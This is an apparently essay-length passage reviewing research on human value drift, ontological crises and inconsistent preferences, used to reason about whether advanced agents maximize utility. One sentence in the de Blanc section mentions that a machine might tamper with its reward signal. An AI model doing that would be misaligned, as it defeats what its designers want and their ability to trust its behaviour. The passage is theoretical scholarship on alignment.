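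Still, lapses like these are large losses by the standards of the person who made the pledge. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and stops after five years of a 40-year career keeps $210,000 that their younger self meant to give to other people, and they may not see this as a loss.

### Do people see it coming?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argued that people of all ages expect to change much less than they will. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Everyone rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Half then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the forecasts of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older. The older group always remembered more change than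 the younger group expected, although the gap narrowed with age.

In another of their experiments, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years earlier.

The psychologist and writer Christian Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objected that the study had not followed anybody over time. It compared one group's memories with another group's forecasts, so the memories might be wrong rather than the forecasts. Quoidbach and his colleagues had tried to rule this out with an American survey that measured the same people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.52, close to the 0.51 for remembered change and well below the 0.65 for predicted change. But the survey used a different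 personality questionnaire, and they made no such check for values. Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, since people know what their old favourite band's later albums were like.

Jordan Ellenberg raised a mathematical objection, which David Berreby reported on Big Think. Suppose a man's best friend and his favourite food, hobby, kind of music and kind of holiday each have an 80% chance of being the same in ten years. If you ask him about them one at a time, he should say "the same" every time, which adds up to a forecast of no change. Yet on average one of the five will change, and the chance that none will is only about 33%. Similarly, a woman who now rates tradition 5, and is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7 later, can do no better than to predict 5, though her rating is certain to move by two points.

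One follow-up study avoids Ellenberg's objection. The researchers directly asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change, and found the same gap. But people may misremember how much they have changed, and only a study that follows them over time can solve that problem.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) reports two studies, one that followed 155 American students for a year and one that followed 203 graduating students for four months. Both measured personality and values, and the second also measured quiz scores. Averaged over all the measures, people changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they later remembered. They were especially bad at predicting decline. On most measures, about half the students'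 scores rose and half fell by a similar amount, but few students had expected theirs to fall.

Noise is a problem here too. A student whose values stay the same will still give slightly different answers a year apart, and the researchers will count the difference as change. Her prediction has less of this noise because she makes it just after rating her current values. So even students who predicted their future values perfectly would seem to underestimate change. Noise would also produce roughly equal numbers of students whose ratings rose and students whose ratings fell. The students may really have been too optimistic, but the study probably exaggerates their error.

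The longest test measured life satisfaction, which is not a value. In *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of an American survey of 2,390 people, about nine years apart, and found that 36% had expected too little change, 26% too much, and the rest had been right.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the data and concluded the opposite. They argued that average life satisfaction can stay about the same while each person's rises and falls. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, replied that the direction of change also matters, and that people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected more improvement than they got. They agreed that, ignoring direction, people's life satisfaction had changed by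 an average of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while people had predicted a change of 0.82. Noise could explain the 0.15-point gap.

People probably expect their values to change somewhat less than they will, but nobody has shown convincingly by how much. Even a modest underestimate matters for the argument about value drift. Someone who doesn't expect her values to change has no reason to worry about it, so her calm tells us little about how she would feel if she knew they would.

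### Whether people mind

A utility maximizer that foresaw a change in its goals would normally try to prevent it, like the woman who turns down a job because it would make her want the forest cleared. People often look forward to changing, which Byrnes attributes to their wish for approval, but they don't welcome every change. Before their main studies, Molouki and her colleagues asked 100 people how they would feel if each of the ten values became more important to them, and if it became less important. For every value except conformity, people on average said they would be pleased by an increase and displeased by a decrease.

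Nobody could live by all these answers at once, because the values compete. Someone who comes to care more about power will usually care less, by comparison, about everybody's welfare. Respondents considered each change separately, so they didn't have to say what they would give up. But the answers suggest that people dislike the idea of losing a value they have now, much as a maximizer would.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having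 ceased to exist, and of the man asking for her consent as only a corrupted later self.

Suppose the nobleman does ask in middle age. Parfit thought that the nobleman's wife might reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and that the older man can't release her from it. If so, the nobleman has solved his problem with a commitment device that works even against a lasting and sincere change of mind.

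People easily side with the young man because his ideals are generous, and their sympathy may have little to do with which self came first. Suppose he were instead a young snob who signs a document to evict the peasants and makes his wife promise to hold him to it. At 45 he has become kind and begs her to let him cancel it. Most people would want her to break the promise. A general rule that earlier selves should win would hold people to many foolish decisions they made when they were young.

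The nobleman at least knows what he would be losing and gaining. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses choices in which people know neither. A woman deciding whether to have her first child can't know what it will be like for her, and having the child may change what she cares about. Suppose she would rate the two lives like this, out of 10:

| Who is judging | Life without a child | Life with a child |
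|---|---|---|
| The woman now | 8 | 5 |
| The woman later, if she has no child | 8 | 5 |
| The woman later, if she has a child | 4 | 9 |

Whatever she does, she will later be glad she did it. If she asked a thousand parents and a thousand childless people, and they were all like her, each would recommend their own choice. She might learn from them what each life is like, but not which set of values to judge it by. Paul suggests she ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become.

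The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a more mathematical answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is to weight each self's values and add them up. If the woman gives equal weight to her present and later selves, not having a child scores 8 and having one scores (5 + 9)/2 = 7. If her later self gets more than three quarters of the weight, perhaps because that self will last longer, having a child scores higher. This assumes that a 9 from a mother means the same as a 9 from the woman she used to be, which is far from obvious. A standard utility maximizer gives all the weight to its present values.

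### Who does the judging

People who say their values have changed for the better are judging by their new values. If his wife gave in, the older nobleman might sit contentedly on his estate and smile at the silly ideas he had as a student, whether or not anything of value had been lost. The same is true even of a maximizer. If somebody changed a machine's goal from forests to car parks, it would then rate its car parks very highly.

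It helps to ask both selves:

| | The later self approves | The later self objects |
|---|---|---|
| **The earlier self would have approved** | A student takes up the violin hoping to love music, and comes to love it | A man trains himself to care only about his career, and at 60 wishes he hadn't |
| **The earlier self would have objected** | The nobleman keeps his land and is happy with it | A man starts gambling for fun and develops a craving that he hates |

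The nobleman and the violinist would give the same answer if you asked only their later selves. But the violinist has endorsed her change from start to finish, and it is hard to see what harm it did, while the nobleman has merely undergone his. Most people who are content with their changed values could be like either of them. The panel studies can't be used to determine which, because nobody asked the participants in 2008 what they would think of the people they became by 2020.

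The earlier self can be wrong too. A boy of 15 may be horrified to hear that he will one day enjoy gardening. A fairer test is whether the later self can give reasons that the earlier one would have accepted. If the nobleman had learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, he could have changed his plan without betraying his ideals, because he would still have been trying to help them. At 20, he would not have accepted "I have got used to the house" as a reason. The Philippine bank applied a similar test when it unlocked savings for clients with a hospital bill but not for clients who just wanted the money. The test can't cover everything, because some things, perhaps including parenthood, are hard to appreciate until you already care about them.

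So people's calm about value drift is poor evidence that it is harmless. It also supports the dissolution claim less than it seems to. The nobleman has no fixed scale of values, but he has something definite to protect, and so does anyone who pledges to give for life because they suspect they might otherwise stop.

Human values usually change slowly and people rarely act alone, which is better evidence that drift is harmless. When one volunteer loses interest, another may have just joined, so a charity can carry on for a century although hardly anyone stays devoted to it for life. This protects the cause that the departing volunteer used to care about, as long as people don't all drift the same way at once. The nobleman's peasants had no such protection, because nobody else was going to inherit the land.

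## What happens to people's values when their picture of the world changes

In an ontological crisis, an agent's picture of the world changes and no longer includes the things its goals are about. Parfit's nobleman doesn't have this problem, because he changes his mind about what to do with his land but never doubts that land exists.

### A corridor that is longer than it looked

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a small example of an agent whose picture of the world changes. The agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares, and it has to decide where it should stand now.

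Most people would say the fifth square. But the agent's goal was only a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the last square and a 0 for each of the others. The list doesn't say whether the 1 belongs to "the right end" or to "three steps from the left end". In a four-square corridor these are the same place, but in a five-square corridor they are not:

| Square | Value in the old model | Value if the goal was "the right end" | Value if the goal was "three steps from the left end" |
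|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Not in the model | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc finds the last column a bit of a stretch, and any third answer counterintuitive.

Let U be the old utility function, which gives a number to every state of the old model. Let φ be a map that matches each new state to an old one. Then the agent can value a new state s at

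U(φ(s)).

The agent looks up which old state the new one corresponds to and uses the old state's number. The hard part is choosing the map φ. De Blanc chooses the map that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, to predict a step right from the new fourth square, the agent translates this square into the old third square, steps right in the old model to the old fourth square, and translates back to the new fifth square, which is correct.

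De Blanc had a computer search for the map with the smallest total error. The best result from ten runs matched the new end squares to the old end squares, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new third square about evenly between the old second and third. With this map, the agent goes to the fifth square, as one would intuitively expect.

The method is less convincing for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map assigns a value of about 0.5 to the new third square and 1 to the new fourth. The agent would therefore go to the fourth, which is the wrong square if you count from the left. The map's predictions are also imperfect. If the agent steps right from the new second square, the map gives a 72% chance of landing on the fourth square, although the agent would certainly land on the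 third. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only what it senses, because its senses don't change when its theory does. A person, for example, can want to be warm without having a theory of heat. De Blanc rejects this approach for machines, since a reward signal only stands in for what the designers want and a machine might tamper with it, but he notes that people and animals partly work this way.

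### Keeping the old picture

De Blanc ended by suggesting that researchers find out how human beings deal with ontological crises. In December 2012 Wei Dai suggested that human beings mostly don't deal with them.

Dai imagined a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world is made up of everyday objects, and its goals are about those objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's goals refer to shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't include, so the robot crashes.

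People also learn physics without crashing. According to Dai, this is because they still divide the world into themselves, other people and mere things, and still treat pain as a sort of label attached to a person, although physics has no such labels. They keep their old values along with the old picture, and add rules for consulting physics when it is useful. For example, a cook may know that heat is the movement of molecules and use this to understand her pressure cooker, without asking which movements of molecules make up her guests' enjoyment.

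Dai thought this was clever but doubted it would work in a future with copied or merged minds. There might not even be a principled way to translate human values into physics, in which case Dai thought some nihilism would be legitimate.

Several readers replied that nothing goes wrong for people. One said that knowing apples consist of atoms had never made them harder to eat. Another asked for an example of a serious moral problem that people have today because their picture of the world is outdated. Dai offered the questions of when a foetus begins to feel pain that matters morally and which animals feel such pain. The reader answered that a foetus matters more and more as it develops, that torturing animals for fun is wrong and that eating them is fine, and didn't consider any of this a crisis. Somebody else wanted the foetus's growing importance quantified, and asked at how many months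 the suffering of 100 foetuses matters as much as the suffering of one newborn. The reader who had requested the example asked in reply how many people had ever needed to know that.

A more theoretical reply was that people's values are already about the physical world. Light bounces off an injured dog, a brain recognizes a dog in pain, and somebody feels sorry for it. Every step is physical, so the process gives a value to an arrangement of atoms, even if nobody can write the process down. In de Blanc's terms, people already have a φ in their heads. On this view, a new theory doesn't make anyone's values undefined. Difficulty arises only when people examine their own judgements and want to improve them. Dai objected that the process would have to work for every possible state of the world, and could not see what process would do that.

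Dai's objection seems right for unfamiliar cases. The map in a person's head works well for dogs because people have had plenty of practice with them. For a mind running on a computer, the map's output might depend on whether the screen shows a face.

Other readers said that people do sometimes crash. One had concluded that the universe has no meaning and spent about two weeks depressed, seeing no point in existing. The reader recovered after deciding that they cared about things because their genes and brain made them care, and said that life was now better than before. This is encouraging, but people who never recover from nihilism are less likely to write about it, so such comments may make recovery look more common than it is. Another reader had come across two users of the site who felt such compassion for suffering animals that they wanted to exterminate almost all animals.

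Dai did not consider loss of faith, the human example on LessWrong's wiki, a severe crisis, because a world of people and things is much like a world of gods, people and things, and nothing like a world of particles. A reader objected that someone whose only moral rule was to do what God wants would have no rules left if they stopped believing in God. Dai doubted that anyone lives by that rule, since believers often break what they take to be God's commands. Dai suspected that people who stop believing go back to doing what they were doing all along.

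### Old ideas under new science

If Dai is right, people's old picture of the world should survive their education. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested this by asking 65 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, from fractions to evolution. Science agrees with untrained intuition on half of them, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". It disagrees on the other half, which included "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is true but unintuitive, and "Coats produce heat", which is intuitive but false.

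The students got 84% of the intuitive statements right and 63% of the counterintuitive ones. They were also slower on the counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects, by about a quarter of a second in astronomy and more than half a second for fractions. The mistakes could mean that the students had forgotten their science or never learned it, but when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, the delay was still statistically clear in nine subjects. So students who know that the Earth goes round the sun still seem to have to overrule an older idea before they can say so. Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction* describes a larger version from 2012, in which 150 students were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects.

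Part of the delay may have nothing to do with childhood beliefs, because "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" is simply harder to judge than "steel is denser than foam". But other evidence also suggests that the old ideas survive. A later experiment by Shtulman and a colleague, with 104 younger and 48 older adults, found signs of them more than four decades after people had learned the science.

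In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tried to get rid of the conflict. In one study, students who saw scientific diagrams between the statements were more accurate than students who saw everyday photographs, but no faster. In another, a tutorial that refuted common misconceptions also made 138 students more accurate but no faster. Shtulman and Young also cite research on people with Alzheimer's disease, who fall back on intuitive theories even when they have plenty of time to answer.

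This is good support for the first half of Dai's account, that the old picture survives underneath the new one. Even biology professors at Yale were slower to classify plants than animals as alive. But the experiments did not measure what people cared about, so they can't show whether people's values changed.

### Monks who deny the self

People's ideas about the self bear more on what they care about than their ideas about pennies do. Buddhist philosophers hold that the fear of death depends on the illusion of a self that lasts from one moment to the next, and Parfit also thought that giving up this belief should make people fear death less and care more about others. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) studied Tibetan monks and nuns, whose religion teaches that there is no such self. The researchers therefore expected them to be less afraid of death and more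 generous than other people.

The researchers asked people how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). A separate questionnaire measured, among other fears, how much the loss of the self frightened them. Some groups were also asked to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine and live six months longer, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. The researchers asked how much extra life the dose would have to give the stranger before they would give it up.

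| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would keep the dose even if the stranger gained over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |
| Hindus in India | 57 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.04 | Not asked |
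| Tibetan monks and nuns | 6 | 5.74 | 72% |

All the monks and nuns who answered the question about five years rated their similarity to their future selves as zero, and 95% said they reassure themselves about death by thinking that no self lasts. Yet they feared losing the self far more than anyone else did. Thirty senior monastic scholars, answering as a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23.

The monks and nuns may have read the fear questionnaire's scale backwards. On it, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", the reverse of the scale for the researchers' questions about whether people have a core self. If so, their real score would be 8 − 5.74 = 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But the medicine question didn't use that scale, and the monks' and nuns' answers to it were also far more self-concerned than other people's.

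Nichols and colleagues suggest that the doctrine had not changed the monks' feeling of being the same person over time, which comes from remembering the past and imagining the future. Buddhist philosophers similarly say that argument is enough to remove a belief in the self that comes from philosophy or religion, but that only prolonged meditation can remove the instinctive belief. None of the monks and nuns in the study were long-term meditators.

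The doctrine might even have made them more afraid. A Christian or a Hindu expects their soul to outlive them. A monk who no longer believes in a soul, but can't help feeling that he is the same man who woke up this morning, may see death as the end of the only self he has. But the monks and nuns believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

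In this case, people's values didn't match their stated belief. But the study compared different groups at one time, so it can't show how the monks and nuns felt before their training. The researchers also raise the possibility that some may have thought a monk's life would do more good than a random stranger's. And they cite other experiments in which people's beliefs about the persistence of the self did affect how much they gave to charity.

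### After religion

Many people would expect a loss of faith to damage someone's morals. In a 2019 survey, 44% of Americans said that belief in God is necessary "to be moral and have good values", according to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*.

In *Religious residue*, Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues compared religious people, formerly religious people and people who had never been religious. Their first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. About 21% had left a religion, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. Participants answered questions about their social values, their attitudes to God and how helpful they were to others.

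People who had left religion differed from both other groups and generally fell between them. Further studies, which included New Zealand and measured charitable giving, also found differences between the three groups. So people seem to have kept some of their values and changed others after leaving religion.

This fits Dai's suspicion fairly well. If God's wishes had been these people's only reason to be good, they would have had no more reason than lifelong unbelievers to resemble believers once they stopped believing. But people who leave a religion may never have been its most devout members. They might have scored between the two groups while they were still going to church, in which case their values didn't change when they left.

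Some of the old picture of the world may also remain. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *To Hell With the Devil*, surveyed 925 people and reported that some of religion's more negative beliefs also linger after people leave it. Someone who has given up God but is still a little afraid of hell has changed their picture less than they say. Religion also shapes people through habits and friendships, according to The Conversation's article, and these need not end when belief does. A person's values might therefore take years to change after they lose their faith, and a survey taken in the meantime would find them only partly changed.

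### Reading that free will is an illusion

Experimenters can't take away someone's religion, but they can try to weaken their belief in free will. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some people a passage by the scientist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and others a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. Those who read the argument believed less in free will and cheated more on a test. Other researchers soon reported that texts like Crick's made people more aggressive and less helpful, and some suggested keeping such arguments away from the public.

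*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading or watching material against free will lowered people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the material believed in free will less than about 61% of the comparison group did.

Small experiments with dull results often go unpublished, which makes an effect look larger than it is. After Genschow, Cracco and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate of the material's effect on antisocial behaviour was zero. The uncorrected estimate was an increase of 0.33 standard deviations, which came mostly from small experiments and was 0.50 in published studies but only 0.15 in unpublished ones. The corrected estimates for cheating, conformity and punishment were also zero, though each came from only six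 to nine experiments. The researchers concluded that they had found no evidence that the material changes behaviour, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't.

Attempts to reproduce the results of particular experiments have also failed. *Many Labs 5* repeated Vohs and Schooler's experiment with 621 people, some of whom read an easier text, and found no clear change in cheating or in belief in free will. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* repeated an earlier experiment in which people who read a text that lowered their belief slowed down less after making a mistake on a reaction test. The text lowered belief about as much as before, but the difference in slowing did not reappear.

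Even the change in belief may not be real. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, found that people still reported less belief in free will a day and a week after reading a text arguing against it. The effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment in a way that kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the text. The earlier participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

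People's values didn't change in these experiments, but their picture of the world may not have changed either. Reading a few pages of Crick is a poor test of what happens when someone comes to believe, over years, that nobody could ever have acted otherwise.

Belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, may matter more than belief in free will. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* reports that this belief is the best predictor of helpfulness. The meta-analysis found that texts against free will weaken belief in dualism too, by the same 0.29 standard deviations, so if believing in dualism makes people helpful, these texts should make them less helpful. Its corrected results show no such drop, though the effect of such a small change in belief might be too small to detect.

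### Never needed, or put off

People's values might survive a new theory because they never depended on the old one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things tell good from bad by many separate mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation. It also argues that no single utility function can replace these mechanisms. A baby's cry moves neuroscientists as well as people who have never heard of neurons. This would also explain why the dog lovers in the debate over Turner and Pope's diamond example don't need a definition of a dog.

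The other possibility is that people have put off translating their values into the new theory. They accept the theory, but what they want still depends entirely on their old concepts. This fits the monks and nuns better. By their own scholars' standards, their doctrine ought to change how they feel about death, but it doesn't seem to have.

Either way, people avoid the robot's crash partly because they keep their old picture of the world, which an agent could do with or without a fixed scale of values. A utility maximizer could keep its old model, define its goals in terms of that model, and use the new physics only to make better predictions. A heuristic agent that lost its old concepts would be as stuck as the robot. So the way people avoid the crash supports the dissolution claim less than it seems to.

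The two readings make the same predictions about familiar cases, just as the two translations of the corridor goal do. Their predictions differ when the old concepts stop giving a clear answer. People often care a great deal about such cases and disagree about them, which we wouldn't expect if their values needed no translation.

**Animal minds.** "Pain" might mean whatever makes a creature cry out and pull away, or it might mean a certain kind of activity in its nervous system. Both definitions cover a child who burns her hand. Only the second covers a patient who wakes up during an operation, paralysed but feeling everything. The two definitions may also give different answers about a crab, and anyone who boils crabs has to act on one answer or another. If crabs do feel pain, they suffer while the question remains unsettled, and the cook notices nothing wrong. So the fact that someone doesn't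 see a crisis is weak evidence that there isn't one.

**Embryos.** In everyday thinking, something either is a person or isn't, but an embryo develops gradually, and biology doesn't mark the moment when it becomes one. The reader's sliding scale is a reasonable translation, but it doesn't settle anything until somebody says how quickly personhood increases as the embryo develops. Lawmakers who limit abortion by stage of pregnancy have to name a week, and couples with frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment have to decide what to do with them, and neither can wait for a better concept of a person. Such a concept would not end these disputes anyway, since people also disagree about a woman's rights over her own body.

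It is also hard to say what would count as a successful translation. One reader of Dai's essay pointed out that people who learn they are physical systems have reacted in at least three ways. Some deny it, some redefine free will so they can keep it, and some conclude that free will was a confused idea all along. Each group thinks it is right. The reader also observed that arguments about the moral status of black people and women once depended partly on similar questions about what they were like. In the reader's view, society splits into camps over such questions until one side wins, for whatever social reason, and we tend to call the result a success if it agrees with what we already think.

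Putting off a translation can be sensible. An agent that has walked along the corridor will probably choose better than one that has only seen a plan of it. One of the readers who saw no crisis declined to work out a morality for a superintelligence with a million copies, reasoning that it would be cleverer than the reader and might never exist. That is a fair reason to wait, unless someone has to make an irreversible decision first.

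**Copies of people** would force such decisions. Suppose a town of 1,000 people decides everything by majority vote, and one man makes 1,000 copies of himself. If "one person, one vote" means one vote for each living body, he and his copies have 1,001 votes against everyone else's 999, and they win every time. If it means one vote for each person who was born, all 1,001 share a single vote, even twenty years later, when some have married, moved house and changed their politics. The two rules give the same count for everybody who has lived so far. The town would have to choose between them before its next election, and it couldn't fairly do so by a vote.

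## Whether inconsistency costs people anything, and whether ability reduces it

If people become more consistent as they gain ability and experience, or when they have more at stake, far more capable agents might come close to maximizing expected utility, and human beings would be a poor guide to them. Human beings are a better guide if ability makes little difference. Whether inconsistency harms people also matters, because an agent has little reason to get rid of a harmless habit.

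### The missing victims

Philosophers have discussed money pumps for decades using imaginary people. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for real cases. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, but none described a person who had been repeatedly exploited through circular choices among three or more options. They also checked 200 publications on people who change their minds between two options when a third becomes available, and found no demonstrated losses. When they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs, they received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look.

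Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test. To exploit a customer whose preferences ran in a circle, a real dealer would also have to know that they did, and the customer probably doesn't know this herself. Inconsistency can also be expensive without a dealer, as it may have been for the gym members who overpaid by about $600 each.

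Some inconsistencies aren't worth fixing. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite dinner guest who takes an apple if the basket holds two but takes nothing if it holds only one. Adding a second apple therefore reverses his choice between an apple and nothing. Nobody could make money out of this, because he is following a sensible rule about not taking the last apple.

People can also be consistent and badly wrong. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, to estimate several probabilities about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those whose estimates were more consistent with one another were no more accurate than the rest.

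### Trading on a reversal

The search for losses had more success with an inconsistency that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36, wins $4 | 1 in 36, loses $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36, wins $16 | 25 in 36, loses $1.50 | $3.85 |

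Many people would rather play a safe bet than a long shot, but put a higher price on the long shot. Economists call this a preference reversal too, although it doesn't involve the passage of time.

A woman might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, yet price the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, and be willing to buy or sell at those prices. A dealer could then sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3. She would have no bet and $2 less than she started with.

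Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, Arkes and colleagues found only four that tested whether people lose money as a result. In one of them, *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu traded against people whose preferences reversed. The number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 in a group limited to two such trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit. In a 2003 experiment by Todd Cherry and colleagues, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading and was below 5% after the ninth. The exception was a 1985 experiment in which reversals stayed as common, though each one cost people 39% less on average.

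Arkes and colleagues take these results as evidence that people quickly learn to avoid costly inconsistency. That seems right, but the experiments were also small money pumps that worked on real people for a few rounds. The participants had good conditions for learning, since they faced the same trade repeatedly and could see that they were losing money.

Practice alone reduces inconsistency less reliably. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had people bid for bets in repeated auctions. According to Arkes and colleagues, preference reversals became much rarer over five rounds. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) found no decline over six rounds in a similar study of repeated markets with real money. In a third experiment, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

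### People who trade for a living

In a study published in 2003, the economist John List examined the effects of experience at shows where Americans buy and sell sports cards. He gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value, picked at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a thing doesn't affect how much people want it, about half of them should swap, even if one collectible is more popular. Only about a quarter of the ordinary visitors did, compared with nearly half of the professional dealers. Visitors who were frequent traders swapped about as often as the dealers.

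Trading may have made these people more consistent, or people who part with things easily may be more likely to take up trading. List later gave a randomly chosen group some trading experience and reported that this also weakened their attachment to what they owned, which suggests that experience is at least part of the cause. But dealers see collectibles as stock, so they may swap them willingly and still refuse to part with their belongings at home.

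### Circles that may not be circles

There may also be few victims of money pumps because few people have circular preferences. The best-known evidence that some people do comes from a 1969 study in which Amos Tversky offered people a series of bets. At each step in the series, the prize fell a little and the chance of winning rose a little. Some people chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring bets but the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series, so their choices formed a circle.

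In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that most such evidence can't distinguish circular preferences from changing ones. Take a woman who wakes up each day with one of three rankings, equally often:

- film, dinner, concert
- dinner, concert, film
- concert, film, dinner

Suppose a woman prefers a film to dinner on two days out of three, dinner to a concert on two days out of three, and a concert to a film on two days out of three. An experimenter who recorded her most frequent choices would conclude that her preferences are circular, even though her preferences on any given day are not.

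There is a way to test for this. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "film over dinner", "dinner over concert" and "concert over film". So if someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings,

P(film over dinner) + P(dinner over concert) + P(concert over film) ≤ 2.

Her probabilities add up to exactly 2. If she had made each choice three quarters of the time, the sum would be 2.25, and no mixture of rankings could explain her choices. Regenwetter and his colleagues ran a new version of Tversky's experiment with 18 people and found that mixtures of this kind could explain almost everyone's choices.

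This is a strong objection to the evidence for circular preferences, but it doesn't show that people are expected-utility maximizers. The woman still has no fixed scale of values. Suppose a dealer visited her on a different day for each swap. He could offer her dinner for a concert ticket and a penny, then a film for the dinner and a penny, then a concert ticket for the film and a penny, and she would accept about two offers in three. She would also fail a stricter test, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies to AI models. The test requires one fixed ranking that the chooser follows at least half the time in every comparison.

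### An index of consistency

Most people are neither perfectly consistent nor completely erratic, so economists need a way to measure how consistent they are. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used an index that the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. Their 1,182 participants, a broad sample of Dutch adults, each made 25 choices about how to divide points between a blue account and a red one, with an exchange rate that changed from round to round. A computer then picked one account at random, and the participant kept only the points in that account.

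Here are two rounds for an imaginary participant with 100 tokens to spend in each:

| | Price of a blue point | Price of a red point | What she buys | Cost of her other round's purchase at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 20 blue, 40 red | 95 tokens |
| Round 2 | 2 tokens | 1 token | 35 blue, 30 red | 80 tokens |

In round 1 she chose 20 blue and 40 red points when she could have bought 35 blue and 30 red and had 5 tokens left, so she seems to prefer the first mix. In round 2 she chose 35 blue and 30 red when she could have bought 20 blue and 40 red and had 20 tokens left. If she always wants more points, no scale of values fits both choices.

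The index is the fraction of each budget left after shrinking both by the same percentage until the contradiction disappears. With 95 tokens instead of 100, she could only just have afforded the other mix in round 1, so her choice there no longer shows that she strictly preferred what she bought. This removes the contradiction, so her index is 0.95. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

The index does not measure how much she loses. A dealer who could buy at either round's prices would pay 80 tokens for the first mix and 95 for the second, sell her each for 100, and make 25 tokens. Without a dealer, she still loses by spending more than she needed to in round 1. Both accounts are equally likely to count, so 40 blue points and 20 red would have given her equally good prospects for 80 tokens instead of 100.

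Someone who always put everything in the blue account would score a perfect 1, even though she would often be buying the more expensive points for no reason. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the index to count this kind of mistake too, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

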